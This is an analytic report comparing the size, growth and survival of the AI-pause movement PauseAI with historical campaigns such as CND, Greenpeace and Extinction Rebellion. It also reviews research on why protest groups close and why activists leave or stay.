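The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in early 1958, but Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues (1981) trace its start to 1957 in *If at first you don't succeed*, a critical history in a socialist journal. Scattered local committees against nuclear tests formed a national organization in response to Britain's announcement that it would test its first hydrogen bomb that year. The organization employed a full-time organizer, Peggy Duff, and by December it claimed 115 local groups.

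That organization then merged into CND, and Duff moved with it. CND registered a hundred branches in the first two weeks of February 1958. Duff already had 115 groups, so many of the branches may have been old groups under a new name.

CND also had well-known leaders. Its executive included the politician Michael Foot, the writer J. B. Priestley and Kingsley Martin, who edited the *New Statesman*. Its chairman, the Anglican priest John Collins, had long experience of pressure groups. About 5,000 people came to its first rally, in a Methodist hall in Westminster and several overflow halls.

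CND's most famous event began as the idea of a small pacifist group, the Direct Action Committee, which planned a 52-mile march from London to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston for Easter 1958. The organizers thought they might get around 300 people, according to CND, but about 4,000 set off. The British Peace Committee, an older organization under communist influence, had urged its local groups to help, and a later chair of CND thought this was one reason for the turnout. By the last day there were 8,000 marchers by CND's count, or 10,000 by that of Bulkeley and colleagues.

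The marches then grew every year. Bulkeley and colleagues give 15,000 to 20,000 people for the closing rally in 1959 and about 150,000 in 1961. The estimates they report for 1960 range from 30,000 to 100,000, a spread wide enough to cast doubt on all the later figures. The number of local groups is probably more reliable, because organizers had to write to them. In spring 1960 CND had 500 adult groups, 100 college groups and 160 youth groups.

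CND looked after these 760 groups with seven full-time employees, one for every 109 groups. PauseAI UK has two employees for about 20 regular volunteers. Joseph Miller wants more employees, and a small group may well need them to get started. But CND became large with few employees. Its groups could mostly look after themselves, probably because many of their members already knew how to run a meeting from a church, a union or the Labour Party.

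Because CND grew this way, its leaders lost control of the message almost immediately. Before the first rally, they gave the press a cautious statement that called for international negotiations. At the rally, the audience cheered loudest for speakers who condemned the bomb outright. Right afterward, a meeting of supporting groups committed CND to unilateralism, the position that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. PauseAI's leaders fear something similar, and their charter and licence give them much more power to prevent it. A movement that draws its members from other organizations may not be able to keep such tight control.

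CND also had a much larger budget than PauseAI UK. Its £30,000 budget in 1961 would be worth roughly £600,000 to £900,000 today, depending on the price index, which is six to nine times what PauseAI UK spends. But CND's budget was much smaller per marcher, at 20 pence (£4 to £6 in today's money) for each person at the 1961 rally, compared with £100 for each person on PauseAI UK's November march.

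### The slow start of Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace later became household names, but both spent years as small organizations.

David Brower, who had led the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, founded Friends of the Earth in the United States in 1969. Robert O. Anderson, the founder of an oil company, gave it early funding. Brower then went to Europe to encourage people to start similar groups. *The environmental movement in Great Britain* (Rootes, 2013) describes how he met students in London who had failed to interest the National Union of Students in the environment. Brower wanted national branches under international control, but the British persuaded him to let them run their own organization. This arrangement is closer to PauseAI US's than to PauseAI UK's.

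Rootes dates the British branch of Friends of the Earth to 1970, while Prendiville, in *British Environmentalism*, puts its creation in September 1971. Few people noticed the group until its members left a large pile of empty bottles outside the London headquarters of Schweppes, the drinks company, to protest against non-returnable bottles. The Sunday papers printed the photographs, and people who wanted to help flooded the office with calls. Friends of the Earth set up local groups for them to join, and by 1973 there were more than 70.

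Friends of the Earth's early growth is probably the most useful precedent for PauseAI after September 2026. The group hadn't planned to become a grassroots organization, but when it got a rush of callers, it found ways to involve them and had a national network within about two years.

Friends of the Earth's membership grew much more slowly. Government statistics give about 1,000 members in 1971 and 18,000 in 1981. If membership rose by the same percentage every year, it would have been about 2,400 in 1974, when the group was around PauseAI's age. The Independent gives only 12,700 supporters for 1984. Membership became much larger later in the 1980s, after the group began recruiting by post.

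Friends of the Earth was also poor. Richard Sandbrook, an early British activist, remembered that "you never knew where the money was coming from," according to Nyéléni's *Friends of the Earth*.

Greenpeace began in Vancouver as a committee formed to stop an American nuclear test on the Alaskan island of Amchitka. The committee's first large sum came from a concert on 16 October 1970. *Fifty years ago, a Vancouver benefit concert launched Greenpeace* (Mackie, 2020) reports that 10,000 people paid $3 each to hear Joni Mitchell, James Taylor and others, and that the concert made a profit of $17,164. The profit is worth perhaps 140,000 Canadian dollars today, about a third of PauseAI Global's smallest annual budget. Many in the audience presumably came to hear Mitchell, so the attendance is not a measure of Greenpeace's early support.

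Money from a 1970 concert helped send 11 activists toward Amchitka by boat in 1971. In Canada Newswire's *Amchitka the 1970 concert that launched Greenpeace now released*, a press release for the recording, a spokesman says the voyage wouldn't have happened without the concert. The spokesman had a reason to exaggerate, but Zelko, a historian of Greenpeace, also thinks luck played a large part and writes that the group could easily have disappeared after its first campaign.

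Greenpeace remained small and improvised for years. According to the organization, Bobbi Hunter was both chief fundraiser and office manager between 1974 and 1978, and office staff also took turns on the boats. The crew of its first voyage against whaling, in 1975, came home $40,000 in debt, according to The Independent. At the time, its leaders were arguing about whether to open offices everywhere or build a proper structure first. PauseAI has had a similar argument, but it wrote its charter before it was three years old.

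The British branch of Greenpeace had an easier start. Frustrated supporters of Friends of the Earth set it up in 1977, when the campaign against whaling had already made the name famous. By 1981 it had about 30,000 supporters. They had no say in how it was run, and many may have only sent money. Rootes notes that the founders of both groups cared more about effective campaigning than about democracy. Friends of the Earth's local groups gained real influence over the organization only in 1981, after they allied with its staff against the national leaders.

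### The rapid rise of Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise

Extinction Rebellion launched in London on 31 October 2018, three weeks after United Nations scientists published an alarming report on global warming. It had ten founders, some of whom had worked together in the Rising Up! campaign. Within three weeks of the launch, thousands of people were blocking bridges in central London. In April 2019, when the group was less than six months old, police made more than 1,000 arrests at its protests in the city.

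Police arrested about as many people at Extinction Rebellion's protests that month as PauseAI UK brought to its largest march, so the risk of arrest may not fully explain why Stop AI is small. That risk puts many people off, but a group that invites arrest can still grow very large if enough people already care about its subject. By 2018, climate change had been in the news for thirty years and Extinction Rebellion's founders could recruit from a large environmental movement, whereas Stop AI had a few worried people in one city.

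Extinction Rebellion has no formal membership, and its local groups are largely autonomous, so nobody can say exactly how big it was at three and a half, but it was still active. It held its fifth major round of British protests in August 2021, and in July 2022 its Dutch supporters began to block a motorway in The Hague. By the group's own count, police made more than 15,000 arrests there over the next few years. The number of people arrested was lower, because many protesters went back repeatedly.

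The Sunrise Movement, which campaigns for climate policy in the United States, began in April 2017 with five founders. One of them, Sara Blazevic, had coordinated students pressing their universities to sell shares in fossil fuel companies, so Sunrise could start with experienced young organizers on many campuses. Like Humans in Control, it has two legal entities.

Sunrise became famous in November 2018, when its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become speaker of the House of Representatives. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just been elected to Congress, joined them. The sit-in was small compared with the Aldermaston marches, but Ocasio-Cortez's support brought national news coverage to the Green New Deal, a plan for climate and jobs. People who liked the plan could join Sunrise, but there is no reliable early count of how many did.

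### Adjusting for population

The 1961 Aldermaston march ended with a crowd of 150,000, or one in 350 of the United Kingdom's roughly 53 million people. The same share of today's population of about 70 million would be about 200,000 people. PauseAI UK's thousand marchers were one person in 70,000.

That is a 200-fold difference, far too large for counting errors to explain. If the true crowd in 1961 was only 30,000, a fifth of the estimate, it would still be equivalent to 40,000 people now. Even CND's first march, held when the campaign was two months old, began with the equivalent of more than 5,000.

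Adjusting for population also makes SANE look less extraordinary. The United States had about 175 million people in 1958, so SANE's 25,000 members were one in every 7,000 Americans. At that rate, PauseAI UK would have 10,000 members and PauseAI US about 49,000. PauseAI Germany would have 12,000 instead of the 101 it registered in January 2026.

SANE had 130 local chapters, equivalent to about 250 in the United States today, while PauseAI US counted local groups in nine cities in 2025. Forming local groups has been harder for PauseAI US than for SANE in one respect, because people worried about AI can talk to each other online instead.

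At three years old, PauseAI had national groups in more than fifteen countries. SANE and CND each worked in one country, and Friends of the Earth founded its international body in 1971 with people from four. Discord is part of the explanation, because organizers can use it to do some of the work that Brower had to cross the Atlantic to do. But PauseAI's network is spread thinly, and its largest crowd in any one country is small by historical standards.

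### Groups that stayed small or closed early

All six famous groups are remembered because they grew, so comparing PauseAI only with them leaves out the groups that stayed small or shut down. If one protest group in twenty becomes well known, a group could be smaller than every famous one and still be larger than most of the others.

The Direct Action Committee, which planned the first Aldermaston march, never became large. In spring 1961, according to Bulkeley and colleagues, 35 committed supporters set out on a seven-week walk to Holy Loch, a Scottish inlet where American nuclear submarines were based. About 2,000 people joined the last stretch. The resulting fines left the committee £650 in debt, roughly £13,000 to £20,000 today. It paid off the debt and closed that July, four years after it was founded. Many of its activists continued in a newer group.

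CND got the march that made it famous from this committee of a few dozen people. The committee had also persuaded a thousand building workers in Stevenage to stop work for an hour to protest against a missile. So a group can stay about as small as Stop AI and still matter if a larger group picks up its ideas.

In 1958 its American counterpart, Non-Violent Action Against Nuclear Weapons (later the Committee for Non-Violent Action), sent four pacifists across the Pacific in a small boat toward an American test site. Time covered the voyage and SANE's advertisement in the same article. Readers could have assumed the two organizations were similar in size, although SANE had thousands of members and the other group was best known for its crew of four. News coverage is a poor measure of PauseAI's size for the same reason.

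The Student Peace Union is closer to PauseAI in size. It began at American colleges in 1959 and had about 100 members by the end of its first school year. In 1960 it merged with another student group that already had several chapters. By December 1961, when it was more than two and a half years old, it had 1,500 members. It closed in 1964. PauseAI had a smaller reported membership when it was two years old, but it was working in many more places, and with older people, so it was less likely to lose members to graduation.

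Some efforts failed early. In 1972 the British magazine *The Ecologist* tried to unite several environmental organizations in a "Movement for Survival." Prendiville calls this an attempt to create a movement almost by decree, and says that it collapsed when the founding organizations withdrew. Burning Pink, a political party that split from Extinction Rebellion in June 2020, was no longer on the official register by November 2022. Earth Strike began with a Reddit post in 2018 and called for a worldwide general strike in September 2019. Millions of people protested about the climate that month, but they were joining a much broader set of strikes, and nobody can tell how many had heard of Earth Strike.

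Other groups lasted for years but were still forgotten. The Conservation Society, founded in 1966, blamed Britain's environmental problems on economic and population growth before Friends of the Earth existed there. Herring found only three passing references to the society in a history of Friends of the Earth. Herring thinks this is partly because the society was preoccupied with population control, a cause environmentalists later dropped. A list of comparisons drawn from memory would almost certainly omit the society.

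A group can also be tiny at three years old and still succeed later. The party that became Britain's Green Party started in 1973. Green History's *party membership* graphs its early size with a line about 100 members thick, and membership is hard to distinguish from zero until 1978. The party didn't win its first seat in Parliament until 2010, though, and PauseAI's leaders don't think they have nearly that long.

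Even this sample of small groups is biased toward the more successful ones, because it includes only groups that left records. Groups that gave up after a few meetings probably left none. If those groups could be counted, PauseAI would rank even higher.

### PauseAI's size before and after September 2026

Before September 2026, PauseAI was far smaller than SANE, CND and Extinction Rebellion had been at the same age, but fairly ordinary compared with early Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace. It had less support in Britain than Friends of the Earth probably had in 1974, but it was in many more countries. Its staff had fixed jobs, whereas early Greenpeace's took turns in the office and on the boats. PauseAI was probably larger than most protest groups ever started, including the forgotten ones, because it had survived for three years and could pay any staff at all.

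Since September, PauseAI has been larger than an ordinary group of its age, though its crowds are still small beside those of the famous groups. It drew a thousand people in London, half the number of women who marched against nuclear tests in May 1957, before CND existed. If 20,000 people in Britain did sign up, as reported, that is twice as many, relative to population, as SANE had in 1958. But SANE's people were members of some kind who belonged to 130 chapters, and nobody has shown that most of PauseAI's newcomers did more than fill in a form.

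Age may be the wrong basis for this comparison. SANE and CND started just as the public became frightened, whereas PauseAI had existed for more than three years when Evan Hubinger's estimate made the news in September. Counting from then, PauseAI has had about three months. SANE had more than seven months between its first advertisement and the summer of 1958, and Friends of the Earth had about two years between its bottle protest and reaching 70 groups.

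This defense of PauseAI is only partly convincing, because the group had an earlier chance to grow. It began two months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter had put the dangers of AI on front pages, but it stayed small, perhaps because it had no chapters to send newcomers to. By September 2026 it had chapters and people who had run a march before, so if it failed to grow again, it would be harder to blame bad timing.

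A rough target for PauseAI UK is about 50 local groups by early summer 2027, which is what it would have if it organized its new supporters as quickly as SANE did, allowing for population.

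## Turnover and survival in environmental and peace groups

Fifty new local groups would strengthen PauseAI UK only if most of them lasted, and many small protest groups don't. In one large survey of American peace groups, 37% of the small ones closed or gave up peace work between 1988 and 1992. At that rate, PauseAI UK would lose about 18 of the 50 new groups within four years.

### How many peace groups closed as the Cold War ended

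That survey drew on a directory of about 7,700 American peace groups. In 1988, Colwell wrote to all 492 groups with budgets of at least $30,000 (roughly $85,000 today) and to a random 5% of the rest (Colwell and Bond, 1994, *American Peace Movement Organizations*). Of these, 411 replied. Four years later, a team of researchers tried to find all 411 again. They confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace, and presumed that another 33 had closed, because nobody answered the phone and the post office returned the researchers' letters.

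In total, 90 groups (22%) closed. The national rate was probably higher, because the survey covered all the larger groups but only one in twenty of the small ones. Among the larger groups, 39 of 272 closed (14%), compared with 51 of 139 small groups (37%). If the groups that replied were typical, about 35% of all the peace groups in the country closed in four years.

A few of the 33 missing groups may have moved rather than closed. But the survey also started too late to count the first closures. The directory had already shrunk by an eighth in a year, from 8,800 groups in its 1986 edition.

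The small groups that survived also shrank. Their median membership fell from 63 to 45, and their median annual spending fell from $6,250 to $2,800. The weakest groups had presumably closed by then, which should have raised both medians, so the typical survivor may have shrunk more than these figures suggest. Among the larger groups, median membership fell from 1,500 to 1,000, while spending rose from $85,000 to $110,700. Inflation accounts for more than half of that rise.

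The end of the Cold War is the obvious explanation for the closures. The surviving groups reported that the 1991 Gulf War had affected them more than events in the Soviet bloc, but groups that closed because the Soviet threat had faded could not fill in the 1992 questionnaire. The survivors' answers are therefore weak evidence of why the others closed.

### Which groups closed

Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used these records for *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (1995), which found that groups were more likely to close if they were small, lacked public legitimacy, or were in what sociologists call organizational adolescence. A new group can last for a while on its founders' enthusiasm and starting money. The risk of closing rises when both run low, then falls for groups that survive this period. PauseAI, at three and a half years old, may be reaching this stage, although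 the rush of newcomers in September 2026 has probably renewed its enthusiasm.

The causes of closure also varied with the type of group. Small local groups tended to close when they lacked a minimum of structure and resources. National groups survived better if they worked on peace broadly and avoided public ties that damaged their reputation. PauseAI has distanced itself from PauseAI US by withdrawing its endorsement of that group's leaders, though the shared name still links them. But it has kept its focus narrow because it wants one clear demand. Suzanne Staggenborg's comparison of two women's groups in Chicago, described by Colwell and Bond, gives some support to that choice. The centralized group survived and won specific policy changes, but narrowed its goals along the way. The looser group was more inventive but didn't last.

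Environmental groups in a calmer period closed more slowly. In *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009*, Kim (2012) found that 35 of the 177 local groups that had answered a 2003 survey were inactive by January 2010.

| Groups | Period | Closed | Approximate loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 small US peace groups | 1988–1992 | 37% | 11% |
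| 272 larger US peace groups | 1988–1992 | 14% | 4% |
| 76 volunteer-run environmental groups, North Carolina | 2003–2010 | 28% | 5% |
| 101 environmental groups with paid staff, North Carolina | 2003–2010 | 14% | 2% |

Groups with paid staff closed half as often as volunteer-run ones, but Kim found no separate effect of staff after allowing for other differences between the groups, such as their membership and tactics. Among small peace groups, Edwards and Marullo found that those with a moderate degree of professionalism were more likely to close than those run entirely by volunteers. One possible reason is that a volunteer group can stop work for a few months and start again, whereas a group with one employee has to pay a salary every month. PauseAI UK faced this risk in mid-2026, when it had two employees and enough money for about three months.

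Kim estimates that a group with twice as many members had about a quarter lower odds of closing, while the number of volunteers made no clear difference. Volunteer-run groups were also more likely to survive if they were older or if there were many other environmental groups in the same county. A PauseAI group may therefore be more likely to last in a city with many other campaigners, such as Bristol, than in a town where it is the only protest group.

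Two of Kim's other results are less encouraging for PauseAI. Groups that used lawsuits were more likely to close, especially if volunteers ran them, and PauseAI's volunteer lawyers have been looking into suing governments. Local groups that belonged to a larger organization also had nearly three times the odds of closing, though the evidence for this is weaker. Perhaps members are more willing to let a branch close when they can stay in touch with the national organization. These estimates are rough, and less reliable on the size of each effect than on its direction, because Kim tested about a dozen factors at once with only 35 closures, 21 of them among volunteer-run groups.

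Survival is also a low standard for judging a group, because a cautious group can last for decades and achieve little. Kleidman (1994), who compared professionals and volunteers in three American peace campaigns, discusses an old worry that the leaders of such organizations become cautious to protect the organization and their own careers.

*Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010), by Kenneth Andrews, Marshall Ganz and colleagues, examined which of the Sierra Club's hundreds of local organizations gained public recognition, got members involved and developed leaders. Money and favorable surroundings helped. The strongest organizations also had more committed activists, worked on their own capacity and ran a full program of activities. All of them shared a name and a national office, so the differences came largely from what people did locally. PauseAI groups that use the same materials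 could likewise fare very differently. But the study compared the organizations at roughly one point in time, and a strong program may attract committed people as well as depend on them.

### Why people leave, and how often they come back

An organization can also survive while most of its people change. The best research on this comes from the Netherlands, where the peace movement tried to keep out American cruise missiles in the early 1980s. Klandermans and Oegema surveyed the public around the time of a huge demonstration. Of those surveyed, 74% opposed the missiles and 4% went to the demonstration. Klandermans and Oegema gave four reasons people stayed home: they didn't sympathize, nobody had tried to recruit them, they weren't motivated enough, or something got in the way.

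The people who signed up with PauseAI in September had already got past the first two problems. Their remaining problems are motivation and practical obstacles, such as a train fare or a Saturday shift. Organizers can help with travel, as Pull the Plug did with its buses.

*Why Social Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate* (1994), by the same two researchers, followed a later campaign in which millions of Dutch people sent the government postcards opposing the missiles. It separated people who stayed willing but never acted from people who had been willing and changed their minds. The distinction matters for PauseAI's follow-up because people who are still willing may need only a phone call and a date, while those who have changed their minds need persuading again and may face opposing pressure from friends or a political party. Sending a postcard takes little effort, so losses should be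 heavier when a group asks people to give up an evening every week.

Friends influence whether people drop out, even in the last few weeks before a protest. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017) used people's personal networks and motives to predict who would drop out before a national climate demonstration. PauseAI UK could easily test this by asking everyone who registers for a march whether they are coming with someone, and comparing the answers with who turned up.

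Leaving is often temporary, or only a move to another group. As Simiti recounts, Klandermans studied Dutch peace activists while their movement was declining and sorted them into persisters, who stayed; shifters, who went to other causes; and terminators, who gave up activism. Corrigall-Brown (2011), in *Patterns of Protest*, adds people who stop for a few years and then return. The book reports that two thirds of Americans have belonged to a social movement, gone to a protest or done something similar, so a spell of activism is fairly ordinary. A reviewer of the book expects more people to switch groups or take a break, and fewer to leave for good.

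PauseAI's turnover is harder to interpret because people who leave may join another group or come back later. A volunteer who leaves PauseAI UK for Pull the Plug is lost to the chapter but not to the wider campaign against the AI companies. A student who stops volunteering before her exams may return in the summer if someone writes to her. Groups should therefore keep in touch with former volunteers, who already know how to run a stall and may be easier to bring back than strangers are to recruit.

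Some studies focus on activists who never leave. *The Persistent Activist* (Downton and Wehr, 1997) draws on interviews with thirty peace activists in Colorado. It examines their vision, their sense of urgency, whether they felt effective, the support and pressure they got from people around them, and their strategies for continuing. In a later article, *Persistent Pacifism* (1998), Wehr and Downton also asked how creativity helped people keep their commitment over the long term.

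These interviews can suggest why people stay, but they are a poor way to test those explanations. If nearly all the persisters had close friends in the movement, that would prove little unless such friendships were less common among the people who left. PauseAI could learn more by calling twenty of its own inactive volunteers and asking why they stopped.

Some people stop protesting because there are no more protests to attend. *Sustained protest activism and protest cycles* (Walgrave, Botetzagias and colleagues, 2006) studied people in Belgium, Greece and Japan who kept protesting against the Iraq war in 2003 and 2004, and found that whether they stayed active depended partly on whether anyone kept organizing protests. For this reason, PauseAI's target of a public protest every three months is sensible, even if the smaller ones get no press.

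### CND, Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise after their peaks

CND shrank sharply during the 1960s. About 150,000 people joined the end of its march in 1961. In 1964 it held a one-day march instead of the usual four-day one, partly because organizing the big marches had exhausted people. Around 1970 it had about 2,000 national members. March attendance and membership aren't directly comparable, and many supporters in 1961 would never have joined an organization, but CND, which had once had 760 local branches, was plainly a fraction of its old size.

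CND's troubles had several causes, which are hard to rank. In 1960, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others who favored civil disobedience split the leadership by setting up the Committee of 100. The Labour Party voted for unilateral disarmament that year and reversed its decision the next. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. CND had campaigned for this, and many supporters seem to have felt that the worst danger had passed. By the middle of the decade, the people who still wanted to march were spending their time protesting the Vietnam War.

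But CND kept an office, a name and a few thousand loyal members. When a new generation of missiles frightened Europeans around 1980, people had an organization to join, and by 1984 CND had roughly 100,000 national members, far more than ever before. Meyer describes the same pattern in American concern about nuclear weapons. The first wave, after the Second World War, lasted only a few years before fear of the Soviet Union overtook it, and others followed in later decades. PauseAI's leaders could find this encouraging, although CND waited more than fifteen years for its revival.

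The American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals grew quickly in the early 1980s and was declining by 1988. Pam Solo, one of its key staff members, put much of the blame on the campaign itself. According to Colwell and Bond, the problems she listed included power struggles, poor coordination and communication, irresolvable political differences, and too many possible activities with too little direction. A campaign that grows quickly has little time to settle such problems. PauseAI wrote its charter six months before its own period of rapid growth, so it was better prepared than the freeze campaign.

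Extinction Rebellion had its busiest year in 2019. Its October protests led to more than 1,800 arrests, more than in April. During them, a few activists climbed onto an Underground train at Canning Town in east London, and angry commuters dragged them down. Many people in Extinction Rebellion had opposed the idea, but nobody had the power to forbid it. The pandemic then kept crowds off the streets for much of 2020. Activists who wanted more disruption, shifters in Klandermans's terms, went on to start Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil.

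At the start of 2023, Extinction Rebellion UK announced that it would move away from disrupting the public. That April it held a lawful four-day gathering at Parliament, which by its own count drew about 60,000 people. Arrests had fallen far faster than support, though without a membership list nobody can say what share of its 2019 participants remained. Its December 2026 protest with Pull the Plug is a poor measure of its current strength, because AI isn't its main issue.

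Sunrise claimed several hundred local groups, which it calls hubs, around the 2020 election, and had far fewer within a few years. Members argued about race, strategy and how much say the hubs should have. Sunrise had also helped elect a president who promised action on climate change, after which much of the work moved to negotiations in Congress, where local volunteers had little to do. Nobody outside Sunrise appears to have audited the number of hubs at either date, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

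A shrinking movement can change its message in ways that make recruiting harder. Between the two surveys of American peace groups, the surviving groups adopted broader and more radical explanations of the world's problems. Marullo, Ron Pagnucco and Jackie Smith argued that such explanations help keep committed activists but do less to attract the general public. If attention to AI fades, PauseAI's remaining volunteers may want a more radical message, which could make it harder to attract newcomers.

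### What seems to keep people

The evidence is strongest for friendship, although much of it comes from research on why people join or turn up, including the studies by McAdam and by Snow and his colleagues. PauseAI's chapters are supposed to hold monthly social events, but these may do little for the many recruits who arrive alone if they don't make friends there. Introducing new people to two or three others before the event would probably help more than adding another event.

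Friendship matters even more where members risk arrest. The Plowshares movement, a network of mostly Catholic activists who damage weapons and often go to prison for it, has lasted since 1980. Its members belong to close communities that share rituals and help one another with burnout. Stop AI also asks some of its members to take legal risks, but it is two years old, lost two founders in one year, and doesn't appear to have comparable support for its members.

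Han's research on activists and the Sierra Club study both support giving volunteers real responsibility, which the pause groups do unevenly. A volunteer who starts a group in a German city soon runs it, and anyone in Britain can take on a defined task through the chapter's Catalyse tool. PauseAI US's local leaders have demanding jobs but less freedom, and PauseAI Global gives ordinary members no vote. The lack of a vote probably doesn't bother new members, but it may matter more to an organizer in her third year who disagrees with a decision and can only argue or leave.

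Training local leaders is the most likely way to keep small groups from closing, since the small peace groups that failed tended to lack a basic structure. PauseAI has taken this seriously, but the Brussels PauseCon trained about 80 people from fifteen countries, or about five per country, and they have to fill national posts as well as lead groups in towns. If PauseAI UK wanted two trained leaders in each of 50 local groups, it would need 100. It could train them in a year by holding a training weekend each month for eight or nine people. A chapter with two employees could manage this, but it would take up a good deal of their time.

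The case for dues is less direct, because Kim's results concern the number of members and don't isolate what they paid. Dues bring in money and also give early warning that a member may be leaving. If a French member cancels a payment, the treasurer can see it that month and someone can call. Germany's chapter had no dues in 2025, so it lacked both that income and that warning.

A group also needs something it can win fairly soon. In North Carolina, groups that worked more through local and state government were less likely to close. PauseAI's main goal is an international treaty, which a local group can't achieve quickly. Its chapters have found smaller aims, such as the French campaign for safety pledges from municipal candidates and the German statement that 152 professors signed. Volunteers can see these succeed, which may keep them going even if the effect on AI policy is slight.

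Small groups tend to choose too many goals. In the 1988 survey, smaller peace groups picked more major goals than larger ones, which Colwell and Bond thought unrealistic for volunteers with so little money. A group of six people would probably do better to spend six months on one member of Parliament than to take on Parliament, the press and the local university at once.

A group can lose supporters after a win, as CND found in 1963. If governments agreed to test the most powerful AI models before release, many of the thousand people who marched in London might decide that the problem was being dealt with, while PauseAI's organizers would regard the agreement as a first step. The chapters would have to explain this before the agreement was announced, because many supporters would have stopped paying attention by then.

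### Where the comparison breaks down

The peace groups of 1988 lost members while the danger they had organized against was shrinking. AI systems, by contrast, are getting more capable every few months, and each alarming report can bring in new people. PauseAI could therefore have high turnover without shrinking, as long as the news keeps attracting replacements. Growth of this kind is fragile, because in a quiet year the group would depend on the few members who had stayed. Closure rates from the end of the Cold War may be too pessimistic for PauseAI, since they come from a time when the threat was receding. The North Carolina rates, from a period without such a decline, are perhaps a fairer guide, although those groups had been running for 23 years on average.

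Departures are harder to notice in groups that people join online. If a member of a small peace group in 1988 stopped coming to meetings of perhaps a dozen people, someone would notice. A person who mutes PauseAI's Discord server remains on it, and nobody can tell, so an online group can look stable for years after most of its members have stopped taking part. Online groups also lose people more easily, because members who have never met the others don't worry about disappointing them.

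Easy online actions may reduce what people do later. In three experiments with 183 participants in total, people who had taken a small online action for a cause were less willing to go to a discussion or demonstration, or to sign a petition, apparently because they felt they had already done their part. The experiments were too small and too unlike real campaigns to show that Activoice is counterproductive, but PauseAI has good reason to check whether people who send its one-minute emails go on to do anything else.

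PauseAI differs most from these groups in that many of its people think they have only a few years. Downton and Wehr considered urgency among the reasons the Colorado activists persisted, and it clearly motivates people. One PauseAI volunteer gave up his job within two months of joining. But someone who expects a catastrophe by 2029 has a reason to put everything into the campaign now, while an activist who expects to campaign for thirty years has a reason to keep a salary, take holidays and train a successor. Extinction Rebellion also spoke of an emergency, and its organizers had to slow down when the emergency went on.

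A chapter that relies on full-time volunteers, as Germany's does, is especially vulnerable to losing people when their money runs out. If three volunteers started in the same year, each with enough money for two years, the chapter could lose all three within a few months of each other, even if nobody had fallen out or lost faith in the cause. Its leaders could ask each volunteer now when their money will run out, and start training a replacement six months before then.
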